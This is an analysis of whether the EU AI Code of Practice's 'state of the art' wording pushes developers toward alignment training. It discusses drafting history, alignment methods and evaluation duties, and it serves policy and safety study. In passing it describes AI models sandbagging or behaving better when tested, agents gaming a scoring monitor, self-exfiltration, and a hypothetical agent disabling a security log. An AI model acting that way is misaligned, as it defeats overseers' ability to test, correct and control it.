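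A signatory may depart from most of these techniques, for instance because its computer systems are organised differently. It must then use an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify that alternative in its Model Report. These conditions come close to the de facto requirement described earlier.

There is no such arrangement for safety mitigations. The drafters could have paired the objective of reducing dangerous assistance with fine-tuning the model to refuse, so that a signatory that did not fine-tune would have had to find an equivalent and defend it. As the text stands, a signatory has to show that its mitigations as a whole are appropriate, and the AI Office does not measure them against fine-tuning as the default.

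The drafters could also have encouraged alignment training without requiring it, by presuming that a signatory using it complies. Measure 8.1, on responsibility within the company, creates such a presumption for signatories that adopt a listed set of management arrangements. For safety mitigations, the drafters chose plain examples, the weakest of these forms.

They also responded to one risk of misalignment with containment. Appendix 4 treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems as an insider threat. The technique it lists against this is running the model in a sandbox, a closed environment, and it does not list training the model not to escape.

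The drafters may have left safety techniques unnamed because they were less sure which ones worked than they were about encryption and access controls, which security engineers have tested for decades. The missing list shows that no alignment method is a default under the Code, but not that a signatory may go without any.

### How the wording changed between drafts

In two earlier drafts, the phrase did apply to safety mitigations. The same group of independent experts wrote all the versions, so the changes are some evidence of what the group meant.

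The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). It covered safety and security in a single measure. According to Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary on a legal news site, mitigations were to be proportional to the severity of the risk and tailored to the provider's size and resources. Some respondents thought the draft needed more detail on which safety mitigations it required.

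The second draft followed on 19 December (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) split the measure in two and committed signatories to "ensuring that safety mitigations are state-of-the-art". For this purpose, it defined state-of-the-art mitigations as those that best reflected research, technology and experience and used "the best-known procedures for mitigating systemic risks". They did not always have to be the ones that reduced risk the most, because signatories could match them to the level of risk. The draft also encouraged signatories to consider what benefits a mitigation would sacrifice.

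Even in this draft, the commitment that used the phrase did not require any particular technique. The draft listed six mitigations, including fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, but only encouraged signatories to consider them. The drafters explained that the field was still developing and had "few established solutions that are known to work". They preferred an approach based on outcomes because a fixed set of mitigations might become outdated or "actively counterproductive".

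The second draft was more precise about evaluations, counting a method as state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as one of the best indicators of a model's capabilities, tendencies or effects. The drafters proposed a target that 80% of evaluations for the highest level of risk meet this standard. They set no target for safety mitigations, but cautioned that the absence of a target could simply reflect a lack of time.

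*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, March 2025) kept the phrase, asking for safety mitigations that were "proportionate and state-of-the-art", and applied it to security mitigations too. The draft included fine-tuning, alongside monitoring, control protocols and security measures, in an illustration of how a company might plan for the risk of losing control of a model. The drafters noted that they did not endorse the illustration's content. They also dropped all numerical targets.

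The final Code of July 2025 drops the phrase from its commitments on safety and security mitigations. Commitment 5 now requires "appropriate" safety mitigations, and Commitment 6 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The Code also adds the phrase to the opening commitment on the Framework, which did not contain it in the third draft.

The drafters do not appear to have given a reason for removing it. The chairs' statement accompanying the final chapter mentions "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but does not connect either to this change. The drafters may have wanted the Code to follow the Act, since Article 55(1) applies the phrase to evaluations but not to the duty to mitigate, and uses "adequate" for cybersecurity.

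The change in definition is another possible explanation. In December 2024, state-of-the-art mitigations were roughly the best-known ones that suited the risk. The final glossary places the state of the art beyond best practice, at the forefront of the field. If the drafters had kept the old commitment with the new definition, every signatory would have needed cutting-edge mitigations for every systemic risk, including risks that established methods handle well.

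The drafting history makes it difficult to argue that the final Commitment 5 means the same as its predecessors. A provider can point out that the drafters removed the phrase from the text. The AI Office can reply that the drafters never published a decision to lower the standard, and that they strengthened a recital on the same subject.

### Other routes to mitigation

That recital is the best argument that the phrase still applies to training, because it concerns measures across a model's entire lifecycle, including development before release. In the third draft, the corresponding recital mentioned risk management that "builds on state-of-the-art measures". In the final text, signatories recognise that appropriate measures "will often require" them to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced.

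The recital covers mitigation as well as assessment, and it uses the word "appropriate", the standard in Measure 5.1. If the recital guides the meaning of that word, the exception becomes very narrow. Suppose a provider relies on a type of output filter that researchers have since improved on. To use the exception, it would have to prove conclusively that the filter would stop every user from getting help with a biological weapon. Testing alone cannot prove this, because the provider cannot test every prompt a user might write. Unless it can rule out the risk in another way, it would need a better mitigation.

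This argument has several weaknesses. Signatories "commit" to the commitments but only "recognise" the recitals, so a recital can help interpret a duty but is a poor basis for creating one. The word "often" also implies that some appropriate measures fall short of the state of the art even where the exception does not apply, and the recital does not specify which. The exception fits assessment more naturally than mitigation, because a company usually rules out a risk by investigating it, not by mitigating it.

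Even if the recital applies in full, its effect depends on what the AI Office compares. If it compares the provider's filter with other filters, the provider can comply by installing a better one. If it compares all of the provider's safeguards with the most advanced set in the field, and that set includes both filters and alignment training, a provider that did no alignment training has to explain why. The recital refers to any "process, measure, methodology, method, or technique", which supports either comparison.

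Under another recital, if companies can demonstrate equal or better safety by alternative and more efficient means, those means should count as advancing the state of the art. This weakens the case for any single method. If the AI Office suspects a provider with an unusual but effective approach of falling behind, the provider could claim that it is ahead of its competitors.

The duty to have a state-of-the-art Framework offers a different route, because the Framework must outline which safety and security mitigations the signatory would need at each level of risk. It would be odd to call a Framework with obsolete mitigations state of the art. But the signatory only has to describe the mitigations at a high level, and it can plan its risk management well while choosing unusual techniques.

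The earlier wording in the third draft would have made the Framework route stronger. It required the Framework to incorporate "the best known measures and procedures for assessing and mitigating systemic risks", taking into account the published Frameworks of other companies. If all the others had included refusal training, a company that left it out would have had to explain why. The final version requires the Framework to be "at least state-of-the-art" when updated, but doesn't mention the best-known mitigations or other companies' documents. Even in the third draft, the drafters were considering a recital under which a state-of-the-art Framework need not be the most thorough or conservative one if it responded proportionately to the risks.

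The Framework can nevertheless bind a company to its own choices, because Measure 1.2 requires signatories to implement the processes and measures in their Framework. If a company writes in its Framework that it will train its models to refuse requests for help with weapons, it cannot stop doing so without changing the Framework, recording how and why it made the change, and giving the AI Office the new version. A company that never included this training in its Framework would not have that obligation.

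The remaining route is the rule of interpretation, under which signatories agree to read every commitment and measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. They also recognise that reading the text by its purpose is particularly important because AI develops quickly. An official could argue that a provider defeats this purpose by using outdated training when much safer methods are available.

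This argument works best where the text is unclear. It is less convincing when used to restore a word that the drafters removed, or to treat examples as minimum requirements when the glossary distinguishes the two. Because the purpose is to reduce risk, the argument supports any method that does so. It would help the AI Office against a provider whose mitigations, whatever they are, leave a serious risk in place, but would help very little against one that has reduced the risk to an acceptable level without the usual alignment methods.

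## Whether current alignment methods meet the Code's definitions

The Code's definition of "state of the art" differs from the one standards bodies have long used, and the Act does not define the phrase. The alignment methods that most developers use would probably meet the standards bodies' definition but not the Code's.

### The grades in the glossary

The glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted, distinguishes three grades of method:

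- Best practice: the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as those that "best assess and mitigate systemic risks" at a given time.
- State of the art: "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which lies beyond best practice.
- More innovative methods: anything that goes beyond the state of the art. The glossary gives no example.

A method that most developers use is at most best practice under the Code, because the state of the art begins beyond what providers accept as the best available. It may not even be best practice, because providers must regard it as the best way to deal with systemic risk. A company might use human feedback mainly to make a chatbot more helpful, which has little to do with weapons or loss of control.

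Only a few companies have to accept a method. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, the chairs say they drafted the chapter assuming that about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the rules on systemic risk. The glossary does not specify how many of these providers must accept a method, or who decides whether they have.

Under these definitions, "state of the art" can never refer to a method that providers have already agreed on. If every provider agreed that the newest method was the best one, most people would call it state of the art. The glossary would class it as best practice, and nothing would count as state of the art until someone developed something better. The drafters probably wanted the term to keep companies improving their methods, since one recital encourages providers to "advance the state of the art".

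Under the recital, appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art. If the AI Office applied this strictly, a provider that relied only on the usual alignment methods would often have to go further, and matching its competitors would not be enough to show that it met the state of the art.

Commitment 5 calls for "appropriate" safety mitigations. The glossary defines appropriate as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A common alignment method can therefore be appropriate without being state of the art.

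The definition mentions nothing below best practice, so the AI Office could read best practice as the minimum. A provider whose training method was no longer accepted by its peers as the best would then have to show in some other way that its mitigations were appropriate. This reading is the strongest basis in the glossary for putting pressure on a company that ignores common alignment methods. But the provider could still choose any method that met the minimum. It could also reply that the three grades are only illustrations, because the same recital allows a "less advanced" method that conclusively rules out the risk.

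The word "necessary" also helps providers, who can argue that alignment training is unnecessary if filters and restricted access already keep a model's risks acceptable. The AI Office could answer that signatories must include a safety margin that allows for someone circumventing or disabling a mitigation. A second layer of protection may then be necessary even if the first one works in tests.

Signatories must also be able to justify using common methods. Measure 10.1 requires them to record why they chose any best practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative measure they rely on to comply, and to give that record to the AI Office on request. A provider that relies on human feedback therefore needs a better reason than that the method is widely used. This duty does not require the provider to explain why it left out other methods.

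### The standards bodies' definition

ISO/IEC Guide 2 is a vocabulary for standards work that the two main international standards organisations still keep in force (ISO/IEC, 2004). It defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". A single promising experiment would not normally meet that definition, but a method would if many companies had used it for years and others had confirmed the results.

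The Commission has used almost the same wording for AI. In June 2025 it asked the European standards bodies CEN and Cenelec to write harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Its *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) repeats the reference to consolidated findings and adds that the technology must be "accepted as good practice". Under the decision, the state of the art does not necessarily include experimental or technologically immature research.

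The Commission adopted that decision on 23 June 2025, seventeen days before it published the Code. The decision uses "state of the art" to mean something close to what the Code calls "best practice". It covers AI systems but not general-purpose models, so it is only evidence of how the Commission understands "state of the art".

The Code's definition puts less pressure on companies to adopt common methods than a definition based on consolidated findings, even though it sounds stricter. Under the latter, a company that lacks a proven and widely used method falls behind the state of the art. Because the Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, the same company can catch up by adopting a newer method without ever using the common one.

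### Which definition a court might prefer

The wording of Article 55 favours the standards bodies' definition. Point (a) requires standardised protocols and tools, and experimental tools are hard to standardise. Recital 121 of the Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, supports the same reading because it calls for harmonised standards to "reflect the state of the art". Standards bodies work by consensus and often take years, so their standards can rarely include the newest research. Yet a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with Article 55, which would make little sense if the Article required methods too new for any standard to include.

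A lawyer could find support for the Code's definition elsewhere in the Act. Article 8, on high-risk systems, refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", but Article 55 omits "generally acknowledged". The legislature may have wanted a higher standard for the most advanced models. The purpose of the rules also supports this definition, since these models can develop abilities that older tests were not designed to find, and a provider that used only long-established tests might miss a new danger.

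On balance, the text supports a definition based on consolidated findings, but a court would probably not let providers use obsolete tests just because experts had once agreed on them. It could adopt a standard close to Germany's middle grade, under which a technique can count before most practitioners have accepted it. For alignment training, that standard would include methods with good evidence but few users.

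The Code's glossary would not prevent a court from taking this view. Its definitions cover terms only as the chapter uses them, and the Act's own definitions take precedence where they exist. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may also show compliance in other ways, and a company that has not signed the Code has not agreed to the glossary. Signatories accept that the chapter must be read in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act, so they would have difficulty relying on the glossary if that guidance defined the state of the art differently.

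The Commission does not follow the glossary consistently either. On its page about the Code, it describes the chapter's contents as "state-of-the-art", although leading companies already did many of these things. A court could still treat the glossary as evidence of what experts mean by the phrase. A signatory would also find it awkward to dispute a definition it had accepted to show compliance.

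### How the main methods rank

No authority has graded any alignment method. The table gives the most plausible grades under both definitions.

| Method | Code's glossary | ISO/IEC definition |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Best practice, as long as providers still consider it among the best methods | State of the art |
| AI feedback against written principles | Best practice | Probably state of the art |
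| Reasoning over a safety specification | Best practice or state of the art, depending on how broadly one describes the method | Uncertain, because much of the evidence comes from developers |
| Debate and weak-to-strong supervision | State of the art at most | Not yet state of the art |

Human feedback has the longest record, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all described using it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that Meta collected over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for disallowed content. This figure is weak evidence about systemic risk because human feedback was only one of the changes that contributed to it, and disallowed content ranges from insults to instructions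 for making weapons.

Human feedback can also make a model worse in some respects, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a provider that collects more feedback does not necessarily get a safer model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The company traced part of the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

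AI feedback is now common too. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models lists constitutional AI alongside human feedback. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes reinforcement learning that uses feedback from people and AI critics. OpenAI has published a similar technique, in which a model grades answers against written rules. When Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022, human raters judged the resulting models less harmful than similarly helpful models trained on human feedback. As with human feedback, the experiment measured harm in conversations and did not test whether the method made a large-scale disaster less likely.

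OpenAI is the main company to have described training its models to reason over a safety specification. It introduced the method with its o1 models and also used it for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. In OpenAI's own tests, o1 resisted attempts to bypass its refusals better than GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless requests.

This method's classification depends on how broadly one defines it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude and explained that it uses the document to create training data, including data that helps the model learn the document. If the AI Office treated Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches as one method, training a model on a written account of the desired behaviour, it would have a good case for calling that method best practice. If it looked only at OpenAI's procedure, it would find far fewer developers using it and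 might place it at the forefront of research.

It is hard to work out how much each of these three methods lowers systemic risk, because developers usually apply several methods to the same model and test the finished product. Training a leading model twice, with and without one method, would be very expensive. The evidence therefore supports alignment training as a whole better than any particular kind.

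### Debate and weak-to-strong supervision

Debate and weak-to-strong supervision appear much more often in research papers than in descriptions of released models. In weak-to-strong supervision, developers train a stronger model on labels from a weaker one, which stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call weak-to-strong supervision "an open research problem".

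*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how Anthropic had AI agents work on training a strong model with a weak model as its teacher. Anthropic measured how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full potential each training method closed. A score of 0 meant the strong model performed only as well as its teacher, and a score of 1 meant it reached its full potential.

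Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 combined hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had developed their methods on chat tasks. Their best method also worked on tasks the agents had not seen, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the model worse at coding.

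The strong model in this experiment had only about 4 billion parameters. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems it uses to train its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so the result does not rule out success in a better trial. Anthropic also notes that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they are given.

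A method like weak-to-strong supervision can be at the forefront of research and still not be "appropriate", which requires it to be suitable for its purpose. The AI Office has little basis for expecting providers to use weak-to-strong supervision until someone shows that it works on a commercial model. Debate is in a similar position.

### Anthropic's study of automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues carried out their August 2026 study under Anthropic's fellowship programme. They asked whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce common alignment failures. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on one failure at a time, mostly with small models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The ten failures were:

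- sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user;
- complying with harmful requests after a jailbreak;
- obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes;
- power seeking;
- deception;
- hallucination, where it makes claims that its source does not support;
- social bias;
- privacy violations;
- reward hacking, where it exploits a measure of success without doing what the user wants;
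- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each agent wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any results, then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and another AI model checked their code against these rules.

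A separate program scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For every benchmark, it calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

It then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0. This encouraged the agents to improve the behaviour generally, not just on one test. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly weakened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

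According to Anthropic, the best method for each failure closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every comparison, they reduced the unwanted behaviour in conversations run by Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated adversarial scenarios.

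Chen and colleagues compared these methods with proposals from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the best of so many noisy scores overstates how good the method is.

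In the study's next test, which was closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This version had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in Petri. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72% of the gap.

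That 65% is less convincing than the results on small models. In the earlier experiments, the agents never optimised for Petri, so it was a held-out test. Here, Claude Sonnet 5 optimised for Petri directly, which may partly explain its score. Anthropic also developed both the model and its usual training, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

A monitor found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these cases produced a method that the study reported. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

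The study by Chen and colleagues supports the case for alignment training under the Code. The Code's Appendix 1 lists tendencies that can be sources of systemic risk, including power seeking, discriminatory bias, hallucination and using capabilities to deceive people. Chen and colleagues showed that training can reduce all of these on standard tests. Their small models were too weak to show whether the same training would prevent a serious cyberattack or stop a highly capable model from escaping control.

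The agents mostly refined existing techniques. Of their methods against sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own better answers, and 95% of those against power seeking used preference optimisation, a family of methods that includes direct preference optimisation. Providers may already accept those general techniques as best practice. The agents' specific combinations are newer and could count as state of the art under the Code, but under the ISO/IEC definition others would have to confirm them first.

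Training Opus 4.8 on 2,400 examples also shows how hard it can be to grade a method. The training was far more efficient than Anthropic's usual procedure, but the model scored lower, so the method would not qualify under the recital on more efficient alternatives, which requires equal or better safety. A small improvement could make it qualify within weeks.

### When common methods are not enough

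The Opus 4.8 comparison is also some of the best evidence about what a leading developer's full alignment training achieves. That training left 28% of the gap to a perfect score open. Petri is designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures do not measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Still, a company can apply all its usual methods and have a model with measurable alignment failures.

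In a more serious case, a developer could train a new model with every method that leading providers accept, then find in internal tests that the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The accepted methods would not have produced a model that was safe to release.

The Code can deal with such a case because best practice and appropriateness are separate tests. Best practice compares a method with the alternatives, so the best available method may still not work well enough. Appropriateness depends on whether the mitigations achieve their purpose, which under Commitment 5 is to keep systemic risks acceptable. A signatory whose model fails the appropriateness test cannot justify releasing it by pointing out that competitors use the same training. The signatory has to add other mitigations, restrict access or hold the model back.

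A provider that wanted to avoid alignment training could cite such failures to argue that it should not have to use methods that do not work. That argument goes too far, because a method can reduce a risk without removing it and be useful alongside filters and access controls. But the failures make it harder for the AI Office to insist on one method. The Office would have a stronger case if it relied on the model's test results, which show a remaining risk whatever training the provider used.

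A provider could also use an accepted alignment method early in training and lose some of its effect later. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which leading developers now use heavily. The AI Office would therefore need evidence about the finished model.

Alignment training can also make that evidence harder to interpret. Measure 7.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to describe the limitations of their safety mitigations, for example that training on bad behaviour can make future cases harder to identify. A model may also learn to recognise tests and behave better during them. Chen and colleagues checked for this when they trained the early version of Opus 4.8, and rejected any solution that made the model more aware that it was being evaluated. Without a similar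 check, a provider could not tell whether a better score meant the model had become safer.

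## How evaluation duties put pressure on training

The Code requires signatories to test their models with at least state-of-the-art methods, but lets them choose their own safety mitigations. They must also act on the results. If the tests show that a model circumvents its operators' control, and no filter or access restriction lowers the risk enough, the provider has to train the model differently or keep it off the market. This is the strongest indirect route from the state-of-the-art clause to alignment training, because it does not depend on a disputed reading of "appropriate".

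### From a listed risk to a release decision

Signatories must include loss of control in their assessment. Measure 2.1 requires them to identify four specified systemic risks, whatever else their own analysis finds: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In the text that Zacherl reproduces, Appendix 1.4 defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its possible causes include misalignment, deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

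Misalignment also comes first in Appendix 1.3.2 of the Code, which lists propensities that can be sources of systemic risk. Propensities are what a model tends to do, as distinct from its capabilities. Alignment training mainly changes propensities, so the Code requires signatories to look for the problem that this training is meant to solve. The concern extends beyond Europe. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, list the Code and California's Senate Bill 53 among recent legal frameworks that address loss of control.

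Under Measure 3.2, the signatory then has to test the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The methods must also suit the risk. A test that ignores propensities is poorly suited to a risk that can arise from misalignment, so the words "and/or" probably don't let a signatory test capabilities alone for such a risk.

A model might hide how it would behave outside the test, so Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use techniques that minimise the risk of the model deceiving evaluators, for example by sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). The test conditions must also match the expected use, so a signatory that plans to sell an agent with access to email and code has to test it with equivalent tools. Where appropriate, testers get the model's chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes out) and the version with the fewest safety mitigations.

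Next, the signatory compares the results with its own acceptance criteria. For each specified risk, Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory must explain how it uses the tiers to decide what is acceptable, and justify why that keeps the risk acceptable. It must also include a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the test, the test missed something, or the safeguards fail because someone circumvents them or the model subverts them. The margin must be appropriate for the risk, but the Code does not specify its size.

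Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable after this comparison. Otherwise it must implement mitigations, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess the risks again. Appendix 3.3 requires it to test whether the mitigations work, and to test them in more depth the more its decision depends on them. If the risks are still unacceptable, it must repeat the process.

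### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a provider tests a new model as an agent on thousands of simulated office tasks. In 4% of the runs, the model does something harmful that its operators have forbidden, such as switching off a security log. The provider has set itself a limit of 1%.

The provider could use either of two mitigations. Output monitoring checks each action before it takes effect and stops 80% of the harmful ones, cutting the rate of harmful actions from 4% to 0.8%. Alignment training makes the behaviour ten times rarer, cutting the rate to 0.4%. Both rates are below 1%, so the provider can install the monitor without changing the model's training.

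If the provider halves its limit to 0.5% as a safety margin for errors in its tests, training alone meets the limit but monitoring alone no longer does.

A better test can have the same effect as a wider margin. Suppose that researchers publish a method that exposes harmful behaviour in 8% of runs of the same model:

| Mitigation | Harmful runs, old test | Harmful runs, better test |
|---|---|---|
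| None | 4% | 8% |
| Output monitoring | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Alignment training | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.08% | 0.16% |

With the better test, monitoring alone does not meet even the original 1% limit. Training alone still meets that limit, but only training and monitoring together meet the stricter one. The last row assumes that the monitor catches the same share of harmful actions after training as before. It could catch a smaller share if training removes the crude cases and leaves the subtle ones.

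A state-of-the-art clause about testing can affect training because it obliges the provider to keep up with better tests, and a better test can show that a mitigation that used to be enough no longer is. This can happen without any change to the provider's duty to mitigate, and without anyone telling the provider which method to use.

### When a duty of result becomes a duty of method

Measure 4.2 imposes a duty of result, which requires the risk to be acceptable but lets the signatory choose how to achieve this. If only one method achieves the result, the measure in effect requires that method.

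In the example, this depends on how good a monitor the provider can get. If a model behaves harmfully in a share p of runs and the monitor stops a share c of those cases, the remaining rate is p × (1 − c). To stay within a limit L, the monitor must satisfy

c ≥ 1 − L/p

With p at 4% and L at 0.5%, the monitor must stop at least 87.5% of harmful actions. A provider that can improve its monitor from 80% to 87.5% can choose between doing that and using alignment training. If it cannot, and has no other substitute, it must use alignment training or give up the release.

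A provider that wants to let people download the model has even fewer options, because it can no longer count on c being above zero. It must then change the model itself to meet even the original limit of 1%.

The duty of result therefore becomes a duty of method when four conditions hold. First, the provider's criteria limit what the model does, not only what it is able to do. Second, no available substitute for alignment training can meet that limit. Third, alignment training can meet it, and the provider can show this. Fourth, the provider wants to go ahead, because Measure 4.2 always allows it to stop.

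Even when all four hold, the provider only has to use some form of alignment training. It would have to use a particular method only if tests showed that the others left too much risk.

### Limits that providers set for themselves

The provider in the example set the 1% limit itself. If it had chosen 2%, halving the limit would have left 1%, and the monitor would have passed. A provider that wants to avoid retraining a model could therefore choose a looser limit or a smaller margin. It would have to justify both in its Framework, but the Code contains no figure that an official could check them against.

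Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find that no major regulatory framework for AI, including the AI Act, states in measurable terms what level of risk is acceptable. They contrast this with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour. They propose that a public authority set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of situations it covers. Statistical tests would then show whether a system stays within that limit. Their proposal is mainly about high-risk systems, and they demonstrate it on automatic braking. For a general-purpose model, an authority would first have to decide what counts as a failure and which of the model's many uses to sample.

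The Code also allows signatories to define their tiers by capability alone. Measure 4.1 requires tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities" and adds that they "may additionally incorporate" propensities. For risks outside the list of four, a signatory can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but for loss of control it must use tiers. It cannot rely solely on a limit like the 1% in the example, and it does not need to set one.

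Defining risk tiers by capability weakens the pressure on training. A model that can copy itself to another server still has that ability after its developer has trained it not to use it, so successful alignment training may leave the model in the same tier. Training can still matter when the signatory decides whether the risk within that tier is acceptable. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of how likely harm is, which depends partly on what the model tends to do. The final decision has to take that estimate into account, so a signatory that found frequent misbehaviour could not ignore it. But the estimate can be as rough as "moderate" or "critical", which leaves much more room for judgement than a percentage.

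Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that capability scores are not enough on their own because they often fail to measure harmful propensities, and he recommends testing for both. His study, prepared for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, is about how to classify models and does not represent the Commission's position. There is still a reasonable argument for starting with capabilities, since a weak model with harmful propensities may be unable to cause large-scale harm, and a capability is often easier to demonstrate than a propensity.

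### Published criteria for loss of control

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the Framework it adopted under the Code, divides loss of control into three tiers. The first covers models that reliably complete multi-step tasks but fall short of expert humans, and that deceive only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. The second covers models that have roughly an expert's impact on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection by various evaluation methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. The third covers models that outperform the best human experts on most complex projects, and for which monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that they are evading human control.

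These tiers describe what a model can do and set no limit on how often it misbehaves. OpenAI calls them exploratory, except where they concern AI systems that improve themselves. Before deployment, OpenAI runs tests with pass marks that it sets in advance, but the summary does not include the marks. The AI Office has access to the full Framework, which may be more precise.

OpenAI's best-defined safety margin also concerns capabilities. The company has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold when it could not rule this out. This can trigger stricter safeguards earlier, but does not determine what they are. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds sufficient mitigations, but its section on safety mitigations does not mention alignment training.

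xAI has used a numerical limit on behaviour. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, the company's 2025 framework allowed it to deploy a system only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK. This benchmark first establishes what a model believes and then gives it a reason to say something else. The limit was measurable and it applied to a propensity, but a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risks, raised another objection. Its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) points out that the threshold was not tied to any specific threat scenario or safeguard. Even if a model had failed, the framework would not have determined whether xAI should retrain it, filter its outputs or restrict access.

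The company also interpreted its limit flexibly. When it released the coding model Grok Code Fast 1, it said the MASK results were not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But according to the LessWrong post, the framework made no exception for coding models. An agent that writes and runs code can arguably do more damage through dishonesty than a chatbot can.

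xAI (2026) issued a newer framework, effective from 30 June, which has no numerical limit in its passages on loss of control. The company measures propensities such as deception and sycophancy, tests agents in closed environments and trains its models against these behaviours. It describes exact loss-of-control scenarios as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". On the decision to accept a remaining risk, its framework shares whole sentences with OpenAI's, including one about reviewing the risk tiers and adding "appropriate safety margins". Neither passage would tell an outsider which test result would stop a release.

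Companies measure misaligned behaviour. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) measures the model's behaviour in two areas, one of which is loss of control, and assesses dangerous capabilities separately. The Anthropic fellows' study of automated alignment researchers also scored models for power seeking, deception and other failures before and after training. But before a test score can serve as a criterion for release, someone has to decide what score is too high and give evidence that the score predicts loss of control in real use.

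That evidence is thin. Vanschoren considers loss-of-control evaluation to be at an early stage. His example of a measure is the length of tasks an AI agent can complete on its own, which is a capability. Benchmarks also exist for tendencies such as power seeking and sycophancy, and he cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations. But he warns that many are narrow and that questions written by other models can be unreliable.

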